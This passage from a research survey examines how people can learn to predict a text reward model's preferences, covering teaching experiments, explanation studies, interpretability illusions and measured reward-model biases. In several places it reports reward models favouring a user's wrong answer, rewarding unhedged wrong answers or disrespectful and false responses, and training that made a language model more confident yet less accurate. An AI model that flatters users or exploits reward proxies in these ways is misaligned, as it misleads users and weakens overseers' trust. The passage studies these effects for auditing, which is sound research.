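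| Condition | Shortfall in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Teacher knows everything about the reader | 6.4 |
| Teacher doesn't know the reader's starting beliefs | 6.9 |
| Reader extends lessons too far or not far enough | 9.7 |
| Teacher doesn't know where the reader makes mistakes | 13.5 |
| All three problems together | 15.1 |
| No teaching | 16.7 |

The teacher lost little by not knowing the reader's starting beliefs, in line with what Devidze and colleagues proved for a different learner. It did much worse when it didn't know the reader's abilities, because it then couldn't work out which questions the reader should leave to the AI. Rough knowledge of those abilities was enough, since the teacher could be off by 25 percentage points about the reader's error rate on each topic with no noticeable loss. The experiment with people avoided this problem because when an AI is always right or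 always wrong on a topic, the best choice of whether to rely on it is the same for everyone.

An auditor of a text reward model also avoids this problem, because the right prediction is whichever response the model scores higher, regardless of the reader's skill. But the auditor still faces readers who extend lessons too far or not far enough, as some of the 14 people with broad or narrow lessons did.

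In another simulation, which used photographs, careful selection mattered most when there were few examples. Four greedily chosen images raised the accuracy of a simulated person working with an AI from 91.0% to 96.3%, while four images chosen only to represent the whole collection raised it to 94.6%. With 14 images, both methods reached 96.5%. Human readers usually see closer to four examples than 14.

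### Giving readers the description

If half the readers can't describe the region an example stands for, a program could describe it for them. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) used a language model to write the descriptions. Their program first searches an embedding for regions in which people tend to misjudge whether to rely on the AI. It then gives the language model 15 examples from inside a region and 5 from outside, and the model writes a short description of how they differ.

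The program tests each description by looking for counterexamples. It finds the outside example that best matches the description and the inside example that matches it worst, adds both to the sets, and prompts for a new description. One region contained pictures of empty highways at night. The first description omitted that the roads were empty, because the captions mentioned cars only when cars were present. After the program added a busy city street as an outside example, the description began to mention traffic.

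Contrast also helped with a set of photographs that all contained apples. The language model called the set "fruit" when it saw only examples from the set, and "apple" when it also saw some from outside the set. Across many such sets, however, the average improvement was small compared with the margins of error.

Finding the right regions was harder than describing them, and even a good description of the wrong region would mislead a reader. When the researchers planted known regions in their data, the program recovered them poorly, scoring 0.17 for text and 0.02 and 0.07 for two sets of images, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Three rival methods did no better on the text.

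The researchers then tested the lessons on people, with 50 participants in each condition. In one task, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs with an AI's help. Those who took the lessons were right 82.6% of the time, compared with 77.2% for those who didn't (p = 0.042 after correcting for multiple tests). People whose lessons used another method's regions, without descriptions, were right 80.4% of the time. That wasn't significantly better than no lessons, but it is close enough to 82.6% that the value of the descriptions remains uncertain.

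In the other task, people answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. The lessons made no difference, with 74.4% correct for the taught group and 75.0% for the untaught. In both tasks, even the untaught participants had read a card about the AI's strengths and weaknesses. Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result. People alone got only 52.8% right, far below the AI's 72.9%, so there was little to gain from overruling it. GPT-3.5's answers also came with explanations, which often included a statement that it was unsure. The difference between the two tasks' results may therefore have little to do with one task being visual and the other verbal.

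### Predicting what a text model will do

Asking people to predict an AI's output tests their understanding of it more directly than asking them to decide when to rely on it, and is closer to what an auditor needs. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked people to predict the output of a program that labels excerpts from movie reviews as positive or negative. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics.

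In one version of the test, participants studied 16 reviews with the program's labels and then predicted its labels for new reviews. They then studied the same 16 reviews again, this time with explanations, and made another round of predictions. In the other version, they saw a review with its label and predicted whether editing some of the words would change the label. Any improvement between the two rounds should come from the explanations, since they were the only new information.

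The researchers made sure that the program was wrong on half the reviews. Otherwise participants could have succeeded by judging the reviews themselves. A test with a reward model would need the same precaution, with half the test pairs being ones where the model disagrees with people. Developers train these models to agree with people, so readers could otherwise predict most of the model's preferences by choosing the response they like better, without learning anything from the examples.

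Without explanations, participants predicted the program's labels correctly 63% of the time, averaged over both versions, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the five kinds of explanation clearly helped. The changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.9 percentage points to a gain of 3.8, with margins of error of about 9 to 13 points, so a moderate benefit could have gone undetected.

Hase and Bansal ran the same tests with a program that uses a table of personal data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. LIME's explanations raised accuracy by 11 points from a baseline of 71% (p = 0.014). This fits the idea that explanations work better when features are named, like the "age" column in a table, than when they are spread across a sentence, like sarcasm. But it was the only significant result among ten comparisons, and it would not remain significant after a strict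 correction for multiple testing.

One failure shows what explanations of text can leave out. The program had labelled a review positive that described a "bittersweet" film "rich with human events". After an edit replaced "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" with other words, the label became negative. LIME had listed all three words but given them tiny weights, so nothing in its explanation suggested that changing them would matter. Only 7 of 13 predictions were right after participants had seen explanations. (The edited sentence was also gibberish in places, a common problem with automatic edits.)

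Participants' ratings of the explanations were poor predictors of how useful the explanations were. On the text task, a rating one point higher on a seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Some participants also said they had trouble remembering what the 16 examples had taught them, since they couldn't look back while making predictions. An auditor can easily fix that by leaving the examples on the screen, but this may not be enough, since some readers ignored rules they had written down themselves.

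Explanations from a much stronger model have brought similar results. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. On follow-ups that changed the context, accuracy rose from 76% to 82%. On those that reversed an assumption in the original question, it rose from 36% to 40%, so most predictions were wrong with or without explanations.

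None of these studies used a text reward model. As of late 2026, there appears to be no published experiment in which people saw examples of a reward model's preferences and then predicted new ones. The existing studies tested related tasks, and their results suggest that an auditor should expect modest accuracy and too much confidence.

### Patterns in any ten sentences

Selected examples can also teach people something false. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports a clear case in BERT, a 2018 language model that turns each sentence into 768 numbers. People often interpret one of these numbers by looking at the sentences that make it largest.

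For number 221, the top sentences from the website Quora asked about the meanings of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and those from a collection of novels described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who had looked at only one collection would have been confident in a wrong interpretation.

To see how common this was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences without explaining how they had chosen each set. Some sets contained the sentences with the highest values for one of BERT's 768 numbers. Others contained the sentences with the highest values for a random direction, which is a random weighted sum of all 768. The rest contained random sentences.

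| Sets of ten sentences | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for one of BERT's numbers | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 38% | 48% |

People saw patterns as readily in the top sentences for a random direction as in those for BERT's own numbers, so a clear pattern is no evidence that a direction has a simple meaning. BERT's numbers averaged 2.5 different patterns each across four collections of text. The bottom row implies that an annotator working alone would see a pattern in about a third of the random sets, so relying on a single reader is risky.

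Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. Each collection covers only a narrow range of possible sentences, so the most extreme sentences in one have little in common with those in another. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the top ten for almost any direction tend to be neighbours that resemble one another for reasons unrelated to that direction. Finally, some annotators find patterns more readily than others. One reported an average of 1.6 per set and another reported 0.56.

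Extreme examples can also be atypical. Among the Quora questions, the 1% furthest from the rest made up 48% of appearances in the top tens. This is why several of BERT's numbers seemed to respond to nested quotation marks. But removing these outliers, or even the most distant 10%, didn't eliminate the illusion.

A reward model's weight vector is also a direction in its hidden state, and the model's highest-scoring responses are the top texts for that direction. An auditor who shows readers the top ten from one pool could lead them to make the same mistake. Unlike a random direction, though, the weight vector was trained on people's preferences, so at least some of the patterns should be real. Comparison pairs should also help because two responses to the same prompt share a topic, so readers can't mistake the topic for the reason one won. Anything else the pairs in a pool have in common could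 still mislead readers.

The researchers recommend checking an interpretation on several collections of text. They found that some directions keep a stable meaning. They looked at pairs made up of a common word and one of BERT's numbers. In 23% to 30% of the pairs in any one collection, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the number increased. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four collections. An auditor can do the equivalent by choosing examples from one pool of prompts and testing the reader's predictions on another.

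### More properties than a reader can follow

Even if every pattern in the examples were real, a reader could follow only some of them. *How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005) measured how many interacting variables people can handle at once by showing them graphs and asking them to choose the correct description. In a two-way interaction, for example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference might be stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. In a three-way interaction, that difference between carrot and chocolate would also depend on a third variable, such as whether the cakes had icing.

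The 30 participants were academics and graduate students experienced in reading such graphs. They were slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and did no better than chance on five-way ones. The researchers concluded that four variables are about the most people can handle.

This limit applies to variables that people have to consider together. If a reward adds up its features, a reader can consider them one at a time, and the limit matters much less. But in the reward model described earlier, which rewarded lists in long answers and penalized them in short ones, two properties interact. If the reward for lists also depended on the topic, the tone and whether the user had asked for a list, the reader would have to consider five interacting properties together.

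A chatbot's answer of a few hundred words can easily vary in 20 ways, including length, order, warmth, jargon, hedging, headings, the number of examples and the accuracy of each claim. Twenty properties form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and a neural network's output can depend on any of these combinations. There are too many for a reader to check, or for a set of examples short enough to read to cover.

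A single pair is hard to interpret even when each property affects the score separately. If two responses differ in ten properties, any of 1,023 combinations could explain the difference in score. A learner that works by elimination would keep each combination until another example ruled it out. People are more likely to settle on one or two. The University of Queensland (2005), where the cake experiment took place, warned that overloaded workers may simplify a task and make the wrong decision.

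Readers may group properties into familiar concepts instead of tracking each one separately. For example, "sounds like a salesman" covers warmth, exclamation marks, superlatives and missing caveats. Psychology research offers good support for this idea. According to *The Magical Mystery Four*, a review of research on working memory, young adults can hold three to five meaningful items in mind, and a familiar concept can count as one item. *How many variables can we track?*, a blog post that quotes news coverage of the cake experiment, gives the example of a baker who treats creaming butter, sugar and egg together as a single step.

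Grouping properties helps only if the reward model treats them alike, as with the reader who lumped tone and formatting together as polish. A model that rewards superlatives but penalizes exclamation marks would confuse a reader who groups both as sounding like a salesman. The reader would have to separate them and go back to tracking several properties at once.

Some preferences also escape notice without taxing anyone's memory, like the one for goblins in OpenAI's reward, because nobody thinks to look for them.

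### Clear examples for limited memories

A teacher can take a learner's limits into account when choosing examples. Patil, Zhu and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, worked this out for people who learn to sort lines into two categories by length. Their learner compares a new line with the examples it remembers and adds up its similarity to each category. Leaving out a few details, the probability that it answers "long" is

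P(long) = L^γ / (L^γ + S^γ)

L is the line's total similarity to the long examples, and S is its total similarity to the short ones. The exponent γ represents memory capacity. A learner with a high γ behaves as if it consulted every example, while one with a low γ behaves as if it recalled only a few at random. A γ of 4.8 best fitted earlier data from people. If L is 6 and S is 5, a learner with that γ answers "long" 71% of the time, and one with a γ of 48 does so more than 99.9% of the time.

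The researchers computed the best 20 examples for both learners. For the high-capacity learner, the examples could be close to the boundary or far from it, as long as they were balanced on either side. The low-capacity learner needed them in two tight groups far from the boundary.

| Examples | Predicted error, low capacity | Predicted error, high capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups far from the boundary | 24.5% | 21.6% |
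| Spread out on both sides | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| Two groups near the boundary | 39.7% | 21.6% |
| Random | 33.2% | 26.2% |

Even a perfect learner would get 21.6% of test items wrong, because the test categories were partly random. The low-capacity learner does worse with examples close to the boundary than with random ones, because it confuses the two groups in memory.

Patil and colleagues then trained 600 people, each on one of the four kinds of set, and people did best with examples chosen for the low-capacity learner. A peer reviewer for NIPS, the conference that published the work, doubted that this shows clear-cut examples are the best strategy, because the random set was the only alternative without idealised examples. The researchers had also searched only among examples with the correct label for their side of the boundary, while the random sets contained some misleading labels. Part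 of the advantage over random examples may therefore come from cleaner labels rather than better placement.

Even so, the result challenges a central idea of the robot methods that near-ties make the best examples. Near-ties suit a learner with a perfect memory but may be the wrong examples for people. This could also help explain why participants in the delivery-robot experiments gained nothing from SCOT's highly informative examples.

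However, lines differ in only one obvious way, so anyone shown a very long line and a very short one can tell that the difference is length. Two responses with very different scores are likely to differ in many ways. The reader will easily remember which one scored higher, but may attribute the higher score to the wrong property.

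## Measurements of what text reward models respond to

Readers would be less likely to credit the wrong property if they had a list of the properties that matter. Participants in the robot studies usually had a list of three to five. An auditor could write such a list for a text reward model only if a few properties that people can name account for most of its scores. Short lists predict preferences fairly well in casual conversation but much less well on broader material. Measurements on reward models also show that some properties don't have one fixed weight.

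### Predicting preferences from a short list

An encouraging early result came from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which used 15,000 pairs of chatbot responses where people had picked the more helpful one. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 properties, such as truthfulness, empathy and assertiveness. A regression then gave each property a fixed weight, adding it if response A had more of the property and subtracting it if B did. The total replaced the difference in scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. On new pairs, the regression predicted the human choice 71.3% of the time. A 52-billion-parameter preference model that Anthropic had trained on the same data was right about 72% of the time. No single property changed the probability of a response being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and agreement with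 the user's views was among the most influential.

This near tie doesn't show that the 23 properties explain the larger model. People often disagree about which response is better, which limits how accurate any predictor can be, and both predictors may have reached that limit. They may also make different mistakes. The regression is wrong on 28.7% of pairs and the larger model on about 28%, so they could disagree on anywhere from less than 1% of pairs, if their mistakes overlap as much as possible, to almost 57%, if they are never wrong about the same pair.

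Sharma and colleagues fitted their regression to human choices, as later studies have generally done. But an auditor wants to predict the reward model's choices, which may differ from people's, so fitting the regression to those would be a more direct test. A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so human disagreement would no longer limit the regression's accuracy, and the remaining errors would show how much the feature list and its fixed weights miss.

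Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, had a program find the properties instead of choosing them in advance. For each of seven collections of preference data, it found 32 recurring ways in which two responses to a prompt can differ, about four of which apply to an average pair. A language model described each difference in words, such as "uses emojis". They measured how well these properties predict preferences by AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random pair that the first response won above a random pair that it lost. Guessing scores 0.5. The named properties averaged 0.672 and an unrestricted reward model averaged 0.766, so the properties captured about two thirds of the reward model's gain over guessing. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which describes a similar method, reports that 5 to 10 concepts account for much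 of the signal in six collections.

The properties also resemble the reasons people give. In one collection where annotators explained their choices in writing, a language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the roughly four properties active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for four inactive properties picked at random.

Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, because correctness might dominate the choice between answers and their method was unlikely to detect correctness. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, later ran the method on a broad mix that includes such questions, and it did much worse.

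| Predictor | Material | Result | Unrestricted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 rated properties (Sharma and colleagues) | Helpfulness of chatbot responses | 71.3% correct | about 72% correct |
| 32 discovered properties per collection (Movva and colleagues) | Mostly subjective conversations | AUC of 0.672 | AUC of 0.766 |
| The same method, run by Wang and colleagues | Broad mix of tasks | 60.4% correct | 83.5% correct |

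On the broad mix, the named properties captured less than a third of the unrestricted model's gain over guessing. The missing property is probably correctness, which is easy to name, but a reader has to work through the mathematics to tell which response is correct.

A short list also leaves out most of the ways two responses can differ. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) asked a language model for reasons to choose one option over another and condensed the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions. These dimensions covered 14% to 17% of the variation between options for moral dilemmas, movies and wines, but only 6% for chatbot responses. The best 15 unnamed directions would cover about seven times as much of the variation between chatbot responses, or roughly 40%. So chatbot responses do vary along a few main directions, but the named dimensions leave out most of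 that variation. These figures describe the responses and not any reward, and a property that varies little could still affect the reward a lot. But a reader comparing two responses sees all the variation, including the 94% outside the named dimensions.

Some evidence suggests that named properties of human choices carry over into reward models. Movva and colleagues studied votes from LMArena, a website where users pick the better of two chatbot responses, and found that refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Users often voted for unsafe answers over correct refusals. The researchers swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs where this property was strongest, then trained a new reward model on the altered data. The new model scored 46.2% on a safety test, compared with 8.9% for the original model and 25% for guessing. A reader who knew only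 that the original model penalised refusals could have predicted many of its failures on that test.

### Reward models with named parts

Developers can also build named features into the reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design. People rate responses for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity, extra layers of the network learn to predict these ratings, and the model combines its predictions in a weighted sum. This design looks like the robot's linear reward, with named features and visible weights.

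Zhang and colleagues point out that the extra ratings are expensive to collect and that the named scores are themselves opaque. Even a reader who knows that helpfulness carries a large weight can't tell what makes the network give a response a high helpfulness score.

*ArmoRM* is a model of this kind, with 19 objectives. Wang and colleagues tested whether reweighting its named scores could fit seven specific preferences, including humour and scientific rigour. After learning from 50 examples, it averaged 42.9% correct, up 0.6 points but still below chance. For humour it stayed at 14.3%. Its developers hadn't designed it for this test, but the result suggests that 19 broad qualities can fail to capture a preference as easy to name as humour.

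Wang and colleagues built a model whose parts have more specific descriptions. It has 20 *experts*, each with its own weights on the hidden state, and a router that uses the prompt to set how much each expert counts. Training favors using few experts at a time and making the experts differ from one another. On the broad mix of tasks, the model was right 83.8% of the time, about the same as an ordinary reward model (83.5%). A reward model built on features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool for finding interpretable patterns inside a network, was right 75.7% of the time.

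Naming the experts reduces accuracy almost not at all here, but the names describe prompts. One expert's description is "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem", and another's is about requests for advice or feedback. A reader can use these labels to see when an expert counts, but not what it rewards, which still depends on thousands of unnamed numbers. The labels are also imprecise. A language model's judgement of whether a prompt fits the description has an average correlation of 0.38 with the weight the router gives the expert. An auditor could use the experts to sort prompts into groups, then look for the properties that are rewarded within each group, but the reader would need a separate short list of properties for every group.

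### Properties with a fixed weight and properties without one

Measurements on the reward models themselves give a more detailed picture. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the leader on a widely used benchmark. Four were recent and strong, and the fifth was an older model based on a network called DeBERTa. All five responded to properties that shouldn't have mattered:

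- Length. Researchers padded correct solutions to mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477. Padding made the older model much more likely to score a correct solution above a wrong one. It had the opposite effect on several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for long answers.
- Hedging. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". Every model also tended to score a wrong answer higher if it came without a hedge.
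- Position. In multiple-choice questions, accuracy depended on where the correct answer stood in the list.
- Agreement. Fein and colleagues took questions that each model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.
- Resemblance to a particular language model's writing. The average correlation with the score was only about 0.1, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

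The last of these would be very hard to explain to a reader, since few people could recognise a particular language model's style, let alone describe it.

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove each influence with a linear correction, much like the one Liu and colleagues used for common flaws in *HARVE*. The direction for hedging, for example, is the average hidden state of hedged answers minus the average for direct ones, scaled to length 1. Call this direction p. Because the last layer is linear, removing p from the hidden state h changes the score to

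corrected score = w · h − (w · p)(p · h)

p · h measures how strongly the property is present in the hidden state, and w · p is the property's weight in the reward model. If p · h is 4 and w · p is 0.5, the correction subtracts 2 points. The weight is the same for every prompt, so the correction can fully succeed only if the property has roughly the same effect across prompts.

It worked well for length and hedging, and in some of the models for position. In the older model, the correlation between score and length on a varied benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The five models' average accuracy on that benchmark fell at most from 70.1% to 69.3%. The robot methods look most promising for these properties, because a reader could learn a single rule for each. The rule would have to be specific to the model, since padding raises an answer's score under one model and lowers it under another.

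The correction failed for agreement because it couldn't reduce the models' agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing it with users who were right, or causing some other harm. Fein and colleagues argue that no single direction could correct for resemblance to a language model's style, because style is entangled with content and its effect varies with the prompt.

The reward for lists described earlier was positive in long answers and negative in short ones, so no fixed weight could capture it. A fixed weight can still look accurate if one context dominates the pool. Suppose a reward model adds 2 points for a confident tone in answers to factual questions and subtracts 3 points for it in medical advice. An auditor has ten pairs of responses, eight factual and two medical, and the responses in each pair differ only in tone. The fixed weight that best fits the ten score differences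 is their average, (8 × 2 − 2 × 3)/10 = 1. It correctly predicts which response scores higher in eight of the ten pairs, but it gets both medical pairs wrong.

Subtracting 1 point for confidence on every question would leave a 1-point bonus on factual questions and increase the medical penalty to 4 points. The weight also depends on the mix of pairs in the pool. With five pairs of each kind, the average is −0.5, and a reader would conclude that confidence lowers the score.

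Real reward models behave somewhat like this. Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to answers and checked whether the reward models favoured higher labels on questions they could answer correctly. Removing the confidence directions from one model raised the correlation between label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. In Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the benchmark leader, the same change lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13. That model had been rewarding confidence more where it was justified, and the change removed much of this useful distinction.

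Human preferences depend on context too, so a perfectly trained reward model's scores would also depend on it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of preference data and found that people chose the more validating response slightly more often on average. The size and direction of the effect depended on whether the user's claim was valid, how open the user was to correction, the subject and how annotators worked. The largest effects in favour of agreement often came where agreement was appropriate. A reader who learned only that the model favours agreement would be right on average but could not reliably predict which response it would score higher in a particular pair.

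Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave ten language models four simple properties of each response as extra inputs: its length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how similar it was to the prompt. The models' AUC for predicting human preferences rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. Each property had only a weak effect by itself, but their interactions influenced the predictions.

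Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, give an example with two answers about autumn leaves. The first explains them correctly in plain text. The second is long, puts key phrases in bold and invents an "autumn hormone". The reward model FsfairX scored the second answer 0.016 higher. A reader or developer who considers only length, the one property some corrections adjust for, would miss the bold text and the invented hormone.

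An existing correction for length raised this model's accuracy from 49.8% to 80.1% on pairs where the better answer had the plainer style, but lowered it from 88.4% to 59.6% on pairs where the better answer had the more elaborate style. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%, so the correction mostly exchanged one set of mistakes for another. Shinoda and colleagues' method, which adjusts fewer than 2% of the network's units, mostly avoided this exchange but also had a much smaller effect. FsfairX scored 49.0% on the plainer-style pairs with this method.

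### What a pool leaves out

Even if an auditor could describe every preference a reward model shows in one pool, the model might behave differently on other text. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) scored every possible single-token response. Tokens are the words and word fragments from which a language model builds text, and each model had either about 128,000 or about 256,000 of them.

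This approach is impractical for responses of even three tokens. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 16 billion possible two-token responses, and a computer that scored a million per second would finish them in four and a half hours. The same computer would need 66 years to score every three-token response. There are about 10^51 possible responses of ten tokens, which is the length of a short sentence.

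Most of those strings are gibberish that an auditor has little reason to care about. The more practical problem is that ordinary responses may not vary in the properties an auditor wants to test. Movva and colleagues call the properties that differ within a collection's pairs its *measurable preferences*. If both responses in every pair are formal, no choice of pairs can show whether a reward model favours informality. Similarly, no choice of pairs can show whether it favours mentions of goblins if no response in the pool contains one.

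How responses vary within a pool depends on how the pool was made. Two of the collections that Movva and colleagues examined, PRISM and Community Alignment, both told participants to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model answered. Community Alignment asked one language model for four responses with diverse values, and these differed more in subject matter. An auditor who drew pairs only from PRISM could learn a lot about refusals but little about topics such as luxury and budget recommendations.

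A property may also appear only in unrepresentative contexts. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the prompt. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. But a reader shown these pairs could easily conclude that the annotators disliked environmentalism. A reward model trained on them could learn the same false rule and apply it to questions about climate policy, and we couldn't detect this using a pool without such questions.

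### When a language model trains on the reward

Rare responses matter more than their numbers suggest because training can make them common. Besides rewarding high scores, developers usually penalise a language model for drifting too far from its starting behaviour. The ideal result of this training has a simple form:

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. Suppose β is 0.1 and one odd response scores 2 points more than all the others, which have equal scores. Its probability relative to theirs grows by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million. If it began as a one-in-a-million response, the trained model would give it more than 99% of the time. A random pool of 10,000 responses from the original model would have only a 1% chance of containing it. Real training usually doesn't go this far, partly because the language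 model has to generate a response before training can reinforce it, but it shifts probability in the same direction.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) measured such a shift. The researchers trained the small language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on scores from the benchmark-leading Skywork reward model. In some runs they subtracted 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens, a standard kind of remedy for overly long answers. They repeated each setting four times.

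| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty worked as intended, and accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. But the language model became more confident, and less accurate on trivia questions when it had to produce the answers itself. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*: after a developer corrects one property, training favors a correlated property more strongly.

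Brevity and confidence are connected. At the strongest setting, dropping a ten-token hedge reduces the length penalty by 0.8 points, and reward models already tend to score unhedged answers higher. Other properties also occur together. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 chatbot responses to people who had described a personal conflict on Reddit and whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. In a pool like this, a reader could easily think a preference for agreement was a preference for brevity, and a developer who penalised length might encourage agreement. In the training experiment, however, the penalty had no significant effect on how readily the language model gave in to users.

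A reader might have learned from a pool of ordinary responses that short answers and confident answers both score well, but wouldn't have learned how much shorter and more confident training would make the answers, or that trivia accuracy would fall by 15 points.

Lamparth and colleagues proved that better statistics on a fixed set of responses can't close this gap. They constructed four cases with the same test responses, the same scores before and after a correction, and the same true quality for every response. The cases differ only in the language model that trains on the corrected reward. In the first, training simply improves the model's answers. In the second, the answers improve but an unwanted property also shifts. In the third, the bias moves to another property and the answers get worse. In the fourth, the correction overshoots and makes the answers worse without moving the bias.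 An auditor would have the same comparison pairs to choose from in all four cases, so no selection method could distinguish them.

Corrections that look successful on a pool also fail in practice, not only in the proof's artificial cases. Lamparth and colleagues rechecked a published correction for length on five reward models. Across a whole pool of responses, it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, all four of the newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them length mattered more than before. When the researchers used one corrected model to pick the best of many solutions to each mathematics problem, its picks were right 3.6 percentage points less often. A reader of comparison pairs also compares responses to the same prompt, so a pool-wide statistic could badly mislead an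 auditor about what the reader will see.

They recommend checking the responses that a reward selects. A developer can briefly train a language model on the reward, or generate many responses to each prompt and keep the highest-scoring one, then measure changes in length, confidence, agreement with users and true quality. They proved that comparing outputs in this way before and after the correction is enough to separate the four cases, provided the evaluator can measure true quality and has listed the properties that might shift. The proof does not cover unlisted properties. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with all this evidence. An auditor could add the selected responses to the pool before choosing pairs, so that readers see some of what training would favour.

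## Tests of explanations written in words and checked by rewriting

An auditor can have a language model describe a property in words and edit a response to have more or less of it, then score the result with the reward model. This way, the auditor doesn't have to fix a list of properties in advance or take every example from a pool. If the score hardly changes, the property probably doesn't explain much. Since 2024, researchers have built several methods on this idea, which differ in where the properties come from and how well they handle clumsy edits.

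### Fifteen attributes and thirty edits

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, still used a fixed list, with 15 attributes including harmlessness, clarity, assertiveness, verbosity and avoiding the question. To explain why a reward model scored one response above another, they had GPT-4o edit both responses for each attribute. GPT-4o picked out the words that bore on the attribute and based its edits on them, making the higher-scored response worse on that attribute and, separately, the lower-scored one better. Each pair therefore yielded 30 new responses.

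Jiang and colleagues treat an attribute as strongly relevant to a reward model's preference if editing it reverses the preference between the edited response and the other original, and as weakly relevant otherwise. An attribute's *preference flip rate* is the share of pairs in which editing it reverses the preference. They computed these rates for three small reward models on three datasets. Only one of the models had trained on the dataset about harmful requests. On that dataset, its preferences flipped most often when edits made a good response more harmful, less sensitive, less neutral or more willing to answer, as expected from its training.

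A flip rate also depends on the gap between the two responses' scores before the edit. An edit that lowers a response's score by 1 point reverses the preference if that response was ahead by 0.5, but not if it was ahead by 3. A dataset full of close pairs will make a reward model look sensitive even to attributes that barely change its scores.

Jiang and colleagues then choose examples to show a person. For each pair, they rank the attributes by how far the edits moved the score, and look for the pair whose ranking best matches the model's overall ranking by flip rate. They measure agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the number of attribute pairings in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairings. If the overall order is harmlessness, relevance, clarity and one pair's order is harmlessness, clarity, relevance, two pairings agree and one doesn't,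 so τ is 1/3.

For the model trained on harmful requests, one highly representative example concerned betting on dog fights. The model preferred a response that avoided the question, and the response's score fell when GPT-4o added more detail about the fights. But the score rose when GPT-4o made the response disrespectful to the user or added false information. Two larger reward models, with 8 billion parameters each, also preferred disrespectful versions.

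A machine teacher would pick the example that rules out the most wrong answers, while Jiang and colleagues pick the most typical one. A typical example gives a reader a fair first impression, but a second one chosen the same way would mostly repeat the first.

The edits can also distinguish two models that rank the original pair the same way. In one case, both models scored a response higher for the pair when it withheld private details about a phone number. Edits to appropriateness, assertiveness, relevance, sensitivity and informativeness each reversed the first model's ranking. Only the edits to sensitivity and informativeness reversed the second model's, which suggests that it gave more weight to privacy and less to manners.

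### One property at a time

A *rewritten pair* consists of a response and a copy that differs, ideally, in one property. Natural pairs are seldom so tidy. Take the earlier reward model with weights of 0.8 on accuracy, 0.48 on confident tone and 0.36 on list formatting. Suppose one response is ahead by 1 unit on accuracy and formatting but behind by 1 on tone. The score difference is

0.8 − 0.48 + 0.36 = 0.68

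This is one equation with three unknown weights. A reader who notices only the list would attribute all 0.68 points to it, nearly twice its real weight. If an editor instead raises the tone of a response by 1 unit and changes nothing else, the score rises by 0.48, and the equation has only one unknown, the weight on tone.

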